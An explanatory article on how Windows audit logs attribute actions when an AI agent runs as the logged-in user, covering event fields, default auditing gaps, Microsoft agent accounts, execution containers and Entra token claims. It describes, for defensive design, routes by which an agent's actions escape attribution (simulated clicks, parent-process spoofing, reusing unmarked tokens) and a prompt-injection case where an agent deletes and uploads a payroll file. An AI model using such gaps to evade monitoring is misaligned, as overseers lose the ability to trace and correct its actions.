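# Telling AI agents' actions from people's in desktop audit trails

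## What an audit trail records when an agent acts as the logged-in user

An audit trail is an operating system's time-ordered record of security-relevant events, such as sign-ins, program starts and file access. Security staff monitor it for signs of intrusion, and investigators use it after an incident to work out who did what. Most entries name a principal, which is an identity, usually an account, that the system grants permissions to and records actions under. In an ordinary office where each person uses their own account, an entry under someone's account has usually meant that they took the action, although malware and shared passwords have always caused occasional exceptions.

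AI agents weaken that link. An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions on a computer, through tools or by operating the screen. On a desktop, it usually runs under the account of the person it works for. Suppose Maya, who handles payroll, asks a coding agent to tidy her Documents folder. At 14:02, a payroll spreadsheet disappears from the folder and a copy goes to a server outside the company. Maya was at her desk the whole time with other windows open, so either she or the agent could have done it.

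The model edits the spreadsheet only through the harness, an ordinary program that runs around it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such agents run. The harness sends the model the instructions and the conversation so far. The model returns structured text that amounts to a tool call, such as a request to run a command or edit a file. The harness parses the request, carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model may be running in a distant data centre, with only the harness on Maya's laptop. Windows treats the harness like any other program she started.

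### How Windows names an actor

When Maya types her password, Windows checks it against its security database and creates an access token. Microsoft's *Access tokens* defines this as an object that describes the security context of a process (a running program) or thread (one line of execution inside a program). The token holds the security identifier (SID) of Maya's account, a unique value that Windows never reassigns. It also holds her groups' SIDs, her privileges, and a logon SID for the current session. A computer can have several sessions at once, each a signed-in environment with its own running programs.

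Every process that runs on Maya's behalf carries a copy of this token. When her desktop starts the agent's harness, the harness gets her SID and session, as do any command shell it starts and anything that shell starts. Netwrix's *AI agents can inherit local admin rights* (2026) points out that Windows has no separate class of permissions for an AI process. Netwrix, which sells software for restricting administrator rights, worries that an agent launched by an administrator gets those rights. The same decades-old mechanism also passes on the user's name. Nothing in Microsoft's list of token contents describes what sort of actor is using the token.

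By default, a new process inherits the account of the process that started it. A sufficiently privileged program can instead start a process under a different account's token, using a function that Microsoft's *CreateProcessAsUserA function (processthreadsapi.h)* documents. Giving an agent its own account requires such a method. A coding agent that Maya launches from her desktop in the usual way runs under her account.

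### The events and their fields

Windows writes its audit events to the Security log, where event 4624 marks a successful sign-in. According to Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on*, Windows generates this event when it creates a logon session, and its New Logon section gives the account's SID, name and Logon ID. The Logon ID links later events to this sign-in, though Microsoft warns elsewhere that these IDs are unique only between reboots of one computer. The event also gives a Logon Type, which describes how the session began: 2 for someone at the machine itself, 3 for access over the network, 4 (batch) for processes that run for a user "without their direct intervention", 5 for a background service and 10 for remote desktop. Maya's agent joins her existing session, so Windows writes no new sign-in event that could label it type 4, although that description seems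 to fit an agent.

Event 4688 marks the start of a program. Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created* lists the fields that matter here:

- Creator Subject: the account that asked for the new process, with its Logon ID.
- Target Subject: the account under which the new process runs, which Windows fills in when creator and target do not share a logon.
- New Process Name and New Process ID: the full path of the program that started, and its number.
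- Creator Process Name and Creator Process ID: the same for the program that started it.
- Process Command Line: the program's name and the arguments that it received.

For the agent's shell, Creator Subject is Maya and there is no separate target to report. Microsoft makes the assumption behind such events explicit in its common format for process records from different products. It defines the Actor as the user who initiated the process creation, and the Acting Process as the process the Actor used to do it. Under these definitions, the harness is a program Maya used to start the shell, just as Notepad would be if it had started the shell.

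File access produces event 4663. According to Microsoft's *4663(S): An attempt was made to access an object*, the event records the Subject (again the account and Logon ID), the Object Name with the file's path, and the Process Name and Process ID of the program that accessed the file. It also records the Accesses, which are the rights the program used, such as ReadData or DELETE. Despite the word "attempt" in its title, the event shows that a program used a right, whereas the related event 4656 shows only that a program requested one.

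A 4663 event with DELETE access does not prove that a file was deleted. Microsoft's *4660(S): An object was deleted* explains that the same event also appears when a program renames a file. Event 4660 appears only when a file is deleted, but it identifies the file by handle ID, the number the program used to refer to the open file, rather than by name. An investigator has to match the two events by handle ID to confirm the deletion and name the file.

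The relevant event for the copy that left the building is 5156, which records a permitted network connection. Microsoft's *5156(S): The Windows Filtering Platform has permitted a connection* lists the program's path, its process ID, the direction, and the addresses and ports at both ends. The event has no field for the local account. To trace the connection to Maya, an investigator uses the process ID to find the 4688 event that recorded the process starting. A process ID identifies a process only while it is running, so the investigator must also check that the times fit.

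### What Windows leaves off by default

Of these events, Windows reliably records the sign-in under its default settings. Microsoft's *Audit policy recommendations* lists Audit Logon as on by default for successful sign-ins and, since Windows 10 version 1809, for failed ones too.

Windows logs program starts only if an administrator turns on process-creation auditing. *Command line process auditing*, by Turner, a Microsoft support engineer, gives the default for this setting as "Not configured" and describes a second setting, also off by default, that adds the command line. With only the first setting on, the log would show that PowerShell started but not the instructions it received. Microsoft made the command line a separate setting because it can contain passwords, which anyone with access to the security events could read. Microsoft recommends enabling process-creation auditing, so a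 well-run company may well have event 4688, but it's less safe to assume that the event includes the command line.

Windows records access to a file only if the general policy for auditing access to objects is on and the file's system access control list (SACL) specifies auditing for that kind of access by that account. The policy's default is "No auditing", according to Microsoft's *Audit object access*, and Microsoft's *Audit File System* states that the default SACLs produce no events. For Windows to record access to the files in Maya's Documents folder, somebody would have had to set up auditing for the folder in advance.

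Network connections fall under the same object-access policy. In *Audit Filtering Platform Connection*, Microsoft generally advises against recording successful connections on workstations because of the volume, since Windows would write an event for every connection made to the system.

### Maya's log

With default settings, then, the Security log has nothing about 14:02. It has one relevant entry, from 08:55 that morning:

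- Event: 4624
- Security ID and Account Name: Maya's
- Logon ID: 0x5a31f
- Logon Type: 2

No sign-off event follows it. The default record names Maya because it shows no one else on the machine. Anyone who concludes from this that Maya deleted the spreadsheet is reasoning by elimination from a list that could never have included an agent.

Now suppose the company had switched everything on and marked the folder, and the agent worked through PowerShell and sent the file with curl, a small transfer program. Maya's account has no administrator rights. The log would look roughly like this, with invented times, numbers and file names.

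| Time | Event | Account and Logon ID | Program | Other fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 08:55:12 | 4624, sign-in | maya, 0x5a31f | svchost.exe | Logon Type 2 |
| 13:58:40 | 4688, program start | maya, 0x5a31f | agent.exe, started by explorer.exe | |
| 14:02:07 | 4688, program start | maya, 0x5a31f | powershell.exe, started by agent.exe | Command line, if the second setting is on |
| 14:02:08 | 4688, program start | maya, 0x5a31f | curl.exe, started by powershell.exe | Command line, as above |
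| 14:02:08 | 4663, file access | maya, 0x5a31f | curl.exe | payroll.xlsx, ReadData |
| 14:02:09 | 5156, connection | no such field | curl.exe | Outbound, outside address, port 443 |
| 14:02:11 | 4663, file access | maya, 0x5a31f | powershell.exe | payroll.xlsx, DELETE |

This is a great deal better than one sign-in, and every field in it is correct. PowerShell did delete the file, under Maya's token, in the session that began at 08:55. (That the spreadsheet went out over the connection is an inference, because event 5156 doesn't include what a program sent. The inference is a good one, since curl.exe had read the file a second earlier.)

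But if Maya had opened PowerShell from her desktop and typed the same commands, Windows would have recorded the same account, Logon ID, file, rights and destination. The only difference in the last five rows would be in the entry for the start of PowerShell, which would give explorer.exe as the creator instead of agent.exe. Process ancestry, the chain of which program started which, is therefore the main evidence that existing logs offer, and it exists here only because the agent happened to act by starting another program.

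### The route the agent takes

Agents have other ways to delete a file, and some of them leave no such chain.

Many harnesses have a built-in file tool, so agent.exe opens and deletes the spreadsheet itself. No new process starts at 14:02, so Windows logs no 4688 event, but the 4663 event lists agent.exe as the Process Name. This is about the best case for attribution if someone has marked the folder for auditing. Otherwise, the file tool leaves less in the log than the shell does.

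An agent can also work through another application's programming interface, for example by having Excel open the workbook or a mail program send it as an attachment. When Excel opens the workbook, the Process Name field records Excel, because that is the program that accessed the file. If Excel was already running, no new process starts. None of these events records the harness's request to Excel.

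Simulated mouse and keyboard input is worse still. Some agents look at screenshots and then move the pointer and press keys, as a person would. If the agent selects the spreadsheet in the Windows file manager and presses Delete, the program in the record is explorer.exe, exactly as it would be for Maya. None of the events above has a field for where a click came from. (An ordinary Delete in the file manager moves the file to the Recycle Bin, which is a kind of renaming, so one would expect the ambiguous 4663 and no 4660.)

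The agent may instead delete the document without touching the local copy. If the company keeps its documents in an online service, the harness can send the service a request with a delegated token, a credential that lets software act there as a particular user. The laptop's log then holds at most a network connection from agent.exe to a familiar address. The service's own log records the deletion, but services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's, a practice South (2025) complains about in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. If Maya's folder synchronises with the service, the synchronising program will remove the local copy a little later, and Windows will attribute that deletion to the program.

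So the audit trail can record the same act, with the same cause, under PowerShell, the agent, Excel, the file manager or a synchronising program, but always under Maya's account.

### Four questions

"Who deleted the file?" bundles together several questions, and it helps to take them apart.

Windows reliably records which account an action ran under. It takes the SID from the access token, and an ordinary program cannot simply choose a different one. For the payroll spreadsheet, the account is Maya's.

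If the right auditing was on, Windows also records which program touched the file, though that program may be many steps removed from the one that decided to touch it.

An audit trail may not show which agent session took an action. A session here is one run of an agent on a task, from the request that opens it to its end. Maya might have had two running at once from the same application, one tidying the folder and one drafting a report. Both would share a Logon ID, because it identifies her sign-in, and their process IDs would differ only if each ran as its own process. The natural place to look is the transcript, the harness's own record of instructions, model output and tool calls. In most agents, however, the transcript is a simple log file without the protection that an operating system gives its logs, and Pirch and colleagues warn that malicious tools can overwrite it.

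The log above doesn't show whose instruction the agent was following. Maya asked for a tidy folder. The agent may have misjudged what counted as clutter, though that would hardly explain the upload. One of the documents it opened may have contained text that the model treated as a command, an attack known as prompt injection. Netwrix gives the example of an agent that summarises a document or browses a web page and acts on language planted in it. Or Maya may have told the agent to send the file. All of these could produce the same rows in the log, and no Windows event has a field that would distinguish them.

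Current designs for making agents visible address different parts of this list. One gives the agent its own account, so the recorded account is no longer Maya's. Another leaves the agent in Maya's session but marks its processes and tokens, and the system can copy that mark into its records. A third runs the agent as before and infers the actor from system activity, such as process ancestry and the timing of events. The last keeps a sealed record of what the agent received and did, in a place where the agent cannot write.

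## The case for giving each agent its own account

Windows already keeps people's actions apart on a shared computer by giving each person an account. If the agent that tidied Maya's folder had its own account, Windows would put that account's SID in the access token of everything the agent ran. The SID would appear in the account fields that events 4624, 4688 and 4663 already have. Nobody would need to add an "agent" field to any event or update the company's log-searching tools to read one.

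An administrator can also manage the agent's permissions like those of any member of staff, for example by denying its account access to the payroll files, and can disable the account while Maya carries on working. The company could set a folder's SACL to audit only the agent's account, which would avoid filling the log with every file Maya opens. Companies have long run backup programs and other background services under their own accounts for much the same reasons.

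An account name comes from the token, so it is also harder to fake than a program's name, which anyone can change by renaming a file. If an agent acted on a planted instruction, the log would still show the agent's own account name, as long as the agent stayed inside that account.

### Microsoft's goals and principles

Microsoft took up this approach on 16 October 2025, when it announced a preview of Copilot Actions, an agent that works on local files by looking at the screen and clicking, typing and scrolling. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page from the same day, sets out three goals for agents on Windows:

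- Non-repudiation: all of an agent's actions are "observable and distinguishable" from a user's.
- Confidentiality: agents that handle users' protected data meet or exceed the security and privacy standards of that data.
- Authorisation: users approve every query for their data and every action.

A separate account meets only half of the first goal. It makes the agent's actions distinguishable from a person's in whatever Windows records, but those actions are observable only if someone also turns on the auditing that Windows leaves off by default.

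Microsoft follows the goals with six principles. Agents are open to attack like any other software, so Windows must be able to contain what they do. Agents must log their activities, which Windows should be able to verify with a tamper-evident audit log. Users should be able to review and approve an agent's plan and watch it run. An agent should have only the privileges its task needs, for specific purposes and limited times, and never more than the user who started it has. No one but the agent's owner should have special access to it, not even administrators or the system account. Agents should process data only for clearly defined purposes.

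Microsoft's blog post *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) lists separate accounts first among four principles, followed by limited and revocable privileges, a trusted signature on every agent, and privacy. Anything Copilot Actions controls runs under the agent's account instead of the logged-on user's, which Microsoft says clearly distinguishes the agent's work from the user's.

An ordinary Windows account would not satisfy all six principles, though. An administrator can reset a local account's password and sign in with it, which is the kind of special access Microsoft wants to rule out. Windows would then log the administrator's actions under the agent's name. Microsoft said it would add stricter rules for agent accounts in stages.

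### The agent workspace

The preview requires a Windows setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Windows can then create agent accounts, which are standard accounts without administrator rights. It can also create an agent workspace for each agent, which in this preview is a separate Windows session with its own desktop, running alongside the user's. Microsoft considers the workspace more efficient than a full virtual machine for common tasks.

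The separate session matters as much as the separate account. If the agent's programs shared Maya's desktop, they might be able to send clicks to windows she had open. Her programs would then carry out the actions, and Windows would record them under her account. In its own session, the agent has its own copy of the file manager, which runs under the agent's account.

Windows treats the agent much like a second person, which caused some odd side effects in the preview. Microsoft lists as a known issue that someone shutting down the computer may get the warning "Someone else is still using this PC" when the other user is Copilot. On some company machines, leftover profiles with names ending in a dollar sign pile up in the user profiles folder.

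The agent still needs files to work on. At first, turning on the setting gave agents read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. A user who objected had to turn the whole setting off. In December 2025, Microsoft added consent for each agent. Windows now asks the user when an agent requests access to the folders, and the user can always allow it, decide every time or never allow it. The choice applies to all six folders together.

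The December update also added connectors, which are servers that let an agent use an application or system tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such links. Windows keeps a registry of connectors and, by default, runs registered ones in a separate session under an agent user account. A connector run this way can use the internet and start programs in the agent's session, but it has no direct access to the user's settings, credentials or open windows, and needs consent to access the user's files.

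To run contained, a connector must be an .exe program with a Windows package identity. Connectors that developers distribute as MCP bundles cannot run this way. A developer who prefers to run a connector in the user's session can ship it unpackaged. So the account recorded in the log may depend on how the developer packaged the software, which an investigator would not think to check.

### Maya's log with an agent account

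If Maya's agent had run entirely in a workspace, with her consent to use her folders, even the default log would show two sign-ins, Maya's at 08:55 and the agent's just before 14:00. These wouldn't settle who deleted the spreadsheet, but nobody could conclude that Maya did it just because no one else was signed in.

With full auditing, the log would look roughly like this. The account name and numbers are again invented.

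| Time | Event | Account and Logon ID | Program | Other fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 08:55:12 | 4624, sign-in | maya, 0x5a31f | svchost.exe | Logon Type 2 |
| 13:58:39 | 4624, sign-in | agent01, 0x9b7c2 | a Windows service | Logon Type depends on how Windows opens the session |
| 13:58:40 | 4688, program start | agent01, 0x9b7c2, as Target Subject | agent.exe, started by a Windows service | Creator Subject is the system account |
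| 14:02:07 | 4688, program start | agent01, 0x9b7c2 | powershell.exe, started by agent.exe | Command line, if that setting is on |
| 14:02:08 | 4688, program start | agent01, 0x9b7c2 | curl.exe, started by powershell.exe | Command line, as above |
| 14:02:08 | 4663, file access | agent01, 0x9b7c2 | curl.exe | payroll.xlsx, ReadData |
| 14:02:09 | 5156, connection | no such field | curl.exe | Outbound, outside address, port 443 |
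| 14:02:11 | 4663, file access | agent01, 0x9b7c2 | powershell.exe | payroll.xlsx, DELETE |

An investigator no longer has to trace PowerShell back to agent.exe to tell the agent's commands from Maya's. The separate account helps even more when the agent works by clicking. If the agent deletes a file through the file manager in the workspace, the program is still explorer.exe, but the account is now agent01. The same is true when the agent opens a workbook in Excel.

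After 13:58, however, only the spreadsheet's path connects these events to Maya. If a colleague used the same computer and also had an agent, an investigator would need another record of which agent account worked for whom. The SID still identifies the account in old entries after the account is deleted, but the investigator can match it to a person only if someone kept that record. The new account name also doesn't show whose instruction the agent was following.

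The workspace can also produce the opposite mistake. Microsoft lets users take control from the agent at any time. If Maya took control and deleted the spreadsheet herself, the file manager in the workspace would presumably still be running as agent01, so the log would attribute the deletion to the agent.

Online copies are another weakness. If the Documents folder syncs with an online service, the sync program runs in Maya's session with her credentials. It would pass the agent's deletion on to the service, which would log the deletion as hers.

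### Execution containers

Microsoft then extended containment from its own agent to other companies' agents. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2 June 2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a kit for software developers. A developer declares which files and network destinations an agent or its code may use, and Windows enforces those limits while it runs. The preview had two main types of isolation, with very different consequences for attribution.

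Like the agent workspace, session isolation runs the agent in a separate session under its own account. Microsoft says Windows attributes all activity from the container to that account's identity, which can be local or come from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organisations. A local account exists on only one computer, so two laptops running the same agent would log it under two unrelated SIDs. An Entra identity could give the agent one name across many computers and online services. Microsoft limited the first release to non-interactive sessions, which seems to exclude agents that work by clicking on a desktop.

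Process isolation runs the agent's code in the user's environment but blocks access to files and network addresses that the developer's policy doesn't allow. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents, which have to respond quickly while a developer works. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot uses it.

Microsoft makes no promise of a separate identity for process isolation. Its documentation for the default Windows container refers to AppContainer, an older Windows sandbox in which a process keeps the user's SID and gains a second one for the container. If MXC works the same way, the account fields in events 4688 and 4663 will still name Maya. The agent could do less damage, but Windows would record the damage as hers. (There may be a clue in the process ancestry. A developer can start contained code through a small program called wxc-exec.exe, which should then appear as the creator of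 whatever it starts.)

In June, according to Microsoft's notes for developers, the preview's default on Windows was process containers, the option that keeps the user's name. Session isolation was experimental and needed both a special flag and a pre-release build of Windows. Microsoft also warned that some of MXC's policies were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary.

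MXC reached general availability on 7 October 2026. In its announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), Microsoft divides its plans for agents into containment, identity and manageability, and defines identity as "distinguishing an agent's activity from a person". MXC supplies the containment. For identity, Microsoft said that Windows would "soon" enable Entra to help tell the two apart, so the October release did not complete the goal that Microsoft had set a year earlier. In late November, Microsoft still wrote in *Build and run agents locally on Windows* that Entra "will help" distinguish agents' actions from people's. The October release also lacked some of the central management tools. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that policies for process containers in Intune, Microsoft's device management service, were still to come.

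The status of session isolation after the release is less clear. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) lists session isolation for Windows 11 without the "experimental" label it gives two other options. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) could be read as calling session isolation experimental, or as applying that label only to the options based on small virtual machines. Both outlets are minor. Most likely, developers can now use session isolation but have to request it, because the process container is still the default.

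This is how the options compared in early December 2026, including Windows 365 for Agents, in which the agent works on a separate computer:

| Arrangement | Account that Windows records | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent workspace for Copilot Actions | Agent account | Preview since November 2025 |
| Contained connectors | Agent user account | Preview since December 2025 |
| MXC process isolation | Probably the person's | Generally available since October 2026 |
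| MXC session isolation, local identity | Local agent account | Experimental in June 2026, apparently available since October |
| MXC session isolation, Entra identity | Agent's Entra identity | Described in June 2026; Entra's help with attribution still to come |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Agent's Entra user, on a cloud PC | Generally available since June 2026 |

### A separate computer as well

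Windows 365 for Agents takes the separation furthest. The agent works on a Cloud PC, a Windows machine in Microsoft's data centres, rather than on the person's own computer. Microsoft says each agent has its own Entra user account, separate from any human's. For each task, the agent checks a Cloud PC out of a shared pool, signs in with that account and checks the machine back in, and the service then resets it. Because the identity is tied to the session, many agents can use the same pool under separate accounts.

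Two of the rules matter especially for attribution. Agents never reuse or impersonate a user's credentials, and only agents can use the machines. The agent therefore signs in to online services under its own name, which removes the problem South raised with those services' logs.

Microsoft Entra is the best evidence that existing tools can work on agents unchanged. Its Conditional Access feature decides whether to let someone sign in, based on things like the state of their device. Microsoft applies it to agent users just as it does to people, and an administrator can block a risky agent with the same kind of policy.

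Maya's agent would not have been running on her laptop, so it could not have deleted the file there directly. It would have worked on a copy in the company's online storage, and the storage service's log would name the agent. Maya and the agent both have Entra identities, and Microsoft says administrators can use several logs to trace a task from her request to the agent's actions.

One drawback of the design is that resetting the Cloud PC would presumably wipe its local Security log too, so a company that wants the equivalent of events 4688 and 4663 has to send them elsewhere before the session ends. Another is that the service is built for organisations that already manage their staff through Entra and Intune, so it doesn't help someone who just wants an agent to tidy a folder on their own laptop.

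### Where separate accounts fall short

An agent on a local computer is only useful if it can reach the user's files. To have her Documents folder tidied, Maya would have had to give agent01 permission to read and change what was in it. The agent could still have deleted the spreadsheet and sent a copy outside the company. The log would correctly show that agent01 did it, so the separate account would still work for attribution. But such broad access falls short of Microsoft's own principle that an agent's privileges should be granular, specific and time-bound, since a user who picks "allow always" gives the agent access to six whole folders with no end date.

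Consent for connectors is broader still, because Microsoft grants file access to the host, the application that the user deals with directly. Once the user agrees to one connector's request for their files, every other connector that the host uses can reach them too. If file auditing is on, an investigator could probably still tell the connectors apart, because each one is a separate .exe and event 4663 records the program's path.

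Microsoft replies that these are previews and that it will add more granular controls before general release. MXC already offers some of this control. A developer can list individual paths as read-only or writable, which could have let Maya's agent read the payroll spreadsheet but not delete it. Preventing the upload would have required a network rule as well.

Shared folders and applications are a harder problem. Agent accounts can use any folder that is open to all signed-in users, such as the public profiles, and by default they can run any application installed for everyone. Microsoft suggests installing applications for particular users, or only for agents. This limits what the agent can start, but a file saved by one account can still cause actions under another. If the agent saves a workbook with a macro in Downloads and Maya later opens it, the macro runs in her Excel under her token,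 and Windows records everything it does as hers. Background services cause a similar problem, because they may do an application's work under an account that belongs to neither Maya nor the agent.

The largest gap is that some agents never get their own account. In Microsoft's example of a developer working with GitHub Copilot, the agent runs in the user's session. This makes sense because a coding agent needs the developer's repositories, tools, settings and sign-ins to online services, and a separate account is supposed to keep most of these out of reach. The developer could copy the sign-ins to the agent's account, but the online services would then still log the agent as the developer. Otherwise, someone has to set up and maintain separate credentials for every service.

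Microsoft said in June that a coding agent and one that processes company data may not need the same guardrails, and that a developer should be able to choose the guardrails within one system. It doesn't argue that every agent should have its own account. This policy is sensible for containment, but it leaves the coding agent's actions under the developer's name. Microsoft proposes to address this by tagging the agent's processes and tokens inside the user's session.

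## The case for marking agent activity inside the user's session

Much of the work people give an agent on their own computer is brief and personal, such as finding a free hour next week, answering a message or fixing a failing test. These tasks need the person's own calendar, mail or files, which an agent in the user's session can already reach. Marking would leave the agent there and add a second name to its actions, so the record of Maya's spreadsheet would show both her account and the agent using it.

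### The cost of an account for every task

*Augmenting Delegated Tokens for AI Agent Identity in Teams* (2026), a four-page draft, makes a detailed case for marking agent activity inside the user's session. Microsoft staff wrote it for the Teams group in April 2026 while working on Entrabot, a research project that connects agents on people's computers to Teams, Microsoft's chat application, and to other office services. At the time, Entrabot gave each agent its own Entra user account, which Microsoft calls an agent user. The staff thought this was right for agents that work alone for days, but wrong for a helper that runs for five minutes.

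Setting up chat and mail for an agent user took 10 to 15 minutes, but the staff wanted a helper to start in under ten seconds. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), a technical reference from May, setting up a mailbox and file storage can take up to 24 hours. An agent user without a Microsoft 365 licence doesn't get a mailbox or file storage.

Creating a new account for each agent task could also fill an organisation's Entra directory, the database of its accounts and other identities. The directory holds 300,000 objects by default once the organisation has verified its internet domain. Every agent user counts towards that limit, and a deleted one counts in full for another 30 days and in part for roughly 30 more. If a company's 5,000 employees each start two agent tasks a day, after 30 days it has used 5,000 × 2 × 30 = 300,000 objects, the whole default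 quota, even if it deletes every account as soon as the task ends. At the same rate, a company with 100,000 employees would hit the limit on the second day.

These figures assume a new account for every session. One permanent agent account per employee would add only 5,000 objects at the smaller company, and each employee would wait only once. But each account would still need a licence to use the office services, and two tasks running at the same time would share an account name.

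The argument from access is stronger. The staff pointed out that an agent user in a separate tenant (another organisation's directory) has no access to the person's calendar or mailbox, however fast Microsoft can create it. Within one company this obstacle is easier to overcome, since Maya could share her calendar with an agent's account as she would with a human assistant. But once she has shared her mail, calendar and documents, the separate account doesn't protect much, and she has done a lot of setup for a five-minute job.

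Leaving the agent on Maya's account without a mark doesn't work either. If her agents start behaving oddly, an administrator can only restrict Maya herself, and then she can't do her own work. Product teams at Microsoft had been putting a label such as "[EntraBot]" at the start of an agent's chat messages, but anyone can type that label.

### The Entrabot proposal

The staff proposed to keep Maya's delegated token and add facts about the agent to it. A token of this kind consists of claims, which are short statements such as the user's identifier or the time the token expires. Entra signs the token, so a service can detect any later change. The new group of claims would contain:

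- agentic: a plain yes, marking the token as an agent's.
- session: a new identifier for each run of the agent.
- owner: the person responsible, here the same as the user.
- client: the agent program that asked for the token.
- scope and constraints: limits such as "read-only" or "chat only".

The session identifier would exist only in the token and in temporary records, so it would not use any of the directory quota. An administrator could cancel one session's token without signing Maya out. This mark would be more informative to an investigator than the name agent01, because it would link the action to Maya and to a particular run of the agent without a separate list of account owners.

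Entra would add the claims only if the program requested its token through a recognised agent route or someone had flagged the program as an agent. Otherwise, the token would be unmarked. An agent might also find and use one of Maya's own unmarked tokens on her laptop, since most such tokens work for whoever holds them. A marked entry would therefore be good evidence that an agent acted, but an unmarked entry would be much weaker evidence that a person did.

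The staff also thought that an agent program couldn't misstate the limits Maya had set, because Entra would issue the claims. This seems too strong, since under their design the program itself would translate her instructions into constraints and send them to Entra. A faulty program could translate them incorrectly, and Entra would then sign the incorrect constraints.

They wanted the Teams group to put a visible AI badge on each agent's messages and include the session identifier in Teams' audit events. They expected the audit benefits to begin as soon as Entra issued the claims. But a signed claim helps an investigator only if the service that receives it logs it, and they warned that without the session identifier, the chat audit would look the same as if Maya had typed the message.

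### What Microsoft adopted

Microsoft now labels the draft "historical" and notes that the work landed in later code changes, though the part that demonstrably landed is narrower than the proposal. Microsoft's *PLAN* (2026), also from April and marked as shipped, aimed to let people from any organisation message through Entrabot without first setting up certificates and an agent user there. Microsoft's *NEXT* (2026) attributes the push to product managers who wanted Teams chat with agents to be as simple as WhatsApp, and to senior staff who objected to the cumbersome setup.

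Entrabot kept separate accounts alongside the lighter mode. Microsoft's *Entrabot Identity Research* still presents an agent with its own agent user, which sends messages from its own account and writes audit events under its own identifier. Microsoft's documentation of agent tokens doesn't include the "agentic" group of claims, but it describes other claims with a similar purpose. Most likely, Entrabot adopted the lightweight chat but Entra did not adopt the proposed format.

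### Naming both the person and the agent

The idea of putting two names in a token is older than AI agents. OAuth, the standard behind most delegated tokens, gained an extension called Token Exchange in 2020, which separates impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, a service can't tell the program from the person. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity and acts as the person's representative. The extension defines an actor claim, "act", to record this:

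```
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "tidy-agent" }
}
```

The first line names the subject, whose access the service should apply, and the second names the party using that access. If tidy-agent passed the job to another agent, the new agent would become the current actor and tidy-agent would be nested one level deeper. A service should use only the subject and the current actor to decide what to allow. The earlier actors are listed for information, which an investigator would want.

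Entra makes a similar distinction with its own claims. In outline, when an agent acts for a user such as Maya, she signs in to an ordinary client program, which gets a token addressed to the agent's blueprint. A blueprint is the template from which an organisation creates agent identities, and it holds their credentials. The client passes the token to the agent's service, which exchanges it, along with proof of the agent's identity, for a new token that an online service such as file storage will accept.

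Microsoft describes these claims in the new token:

- oid identifies the subject, who is Maya in this case.
- azp identifies the agent identity that requested the token.
- xms_sub_fct describes the subject and xms_act_fct the actor, so that a service can recognise an agent.
- idtyp separates a user's context from an application's.

If the agent had used its own agent user instead, oid would identify that account. The documentation lists the blueprint as the actor when describing delegation, but the individual agent identity when describing audit logs. An investigator would want the individual identity, because a company can create many agents from one blueprint.

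This arrangement suits an agent backed by a service better than a program installed on a laptop. Microsoft requires agents to be confidential clients, which are programs that can keep a credential of their own. Desktop programs often can't, so they register as public clients, which the agent platform excludes. Entrabot works around this restriction with a certificate. A coding agent that signs Maya in through her browser as a public client would presumably get a token without agent claims.

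The token would still identify the program in its azp claim, which is enough if only the agent uses that program. But if the agent runs a command-line tool in which Maya has saved her sign-in, the token identifies the same tool whether Maya or the agent typed the command.

*How to Identify AI Agents in Entra Tokens using Facet Claims*, a guide on a technical blog, notes that the new claims leave existing ones such as sub and azp unchanged. Services can therefore keep checking tokens as they did before, but they can also keep logging only Maya's name until someone changes the logging.

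### Microsoft's plan for Windows

For a coding agent in the user's session, Microsoft states that "agent-driven processes and tokens can be tagged for attribution". It doesn't explain who applies the tag, whether it passes to other programs or which log it appears in. "Tokens" could mean Windows access tokens or the delegated tokens for online services, and a claim in a delegated token doesn't automatically appear in the laptop's Security log.

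In October, Microsoft promised that Entra would "soon" help to distinguish the two kinds of activity, so that users could stay productive even when a company had to restrict their agents. In November, at its annual Ignite conference, Microsoft announced "agent-specific identity and risk controls" for local agents, which let security staff restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee (*What's new in Microsoft Agent 365*, Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft labelled the other four highlights in the announcement as previews but gave no release stage for these controls.

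Microsoft was more definite about agents that run on other companies' platforms, such as Salesforce and Amazon. These agents automatically receive an Entra identity once they are connected to Agent 365, Microsoft's management service, and Microsoft expected to finish that rollout in December. These identities don't help with a program running as Maya on her laptop. After the conference, Microsoft's page on local agents still described Entra's help in the future tense, so the marking of local activity was probably unfinished in early December 2026.

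### What a mark on the computer needs

The simplest design would have the harness label itself. A harness could do this today, but a malicious or badly written one could leave the label off. Microsoft's rule for containers is that "an agent cannot be its own security authority", and the same reasoning applies here. Something with more authority than the agent, such as a Windows service that starts approved agents, should set the mark, and the agent should be unable to remove it.

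Windows already has a mark of roughly this kind. Every process has an integrity level, a rank that reflects how far Windows trusts it, and a process can't raise its own. Windows keeps the level in the access token, passes it on to child processes by default, and copies it into the Mandatory Label field of event 4688. An agent mark could work the same way. PowerShell would inherit it from agent.exe and pass it on to curl.exe.

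Windows would have to close a gap in inheritance. A program can name another running process as the parent of the one it is starting, and Windows then gives the new process a copy of that parent's token. An agent with the full freedom of Maya's session could name explorer.exe as the parent and start an unmarked process. Containment would help if it stopped the agent from opening her other processes.

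Work that the agent passes to a running application is harder to mark. Excel got its token when Maya opened it, so if the agent asks Excel to change a workbook, Windows attributes the change to an unmarked program. Marking Excel from then on would also mark Maya's own edits, since she may go back to typing in it. Windows lets one thread of a program temporarily adopt a caller's token, which is how a file server applies each user's permissions. Excel could adopt the agent's marked token this way for a single request, but its developers would have to build that in, as would those of every other application that agents control.

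This doesn't solve the problem of simulated clicks, because a click doesn't carry the caller's token. Windows would need to track which clicks came from software and pass that information through to the resulting file access.

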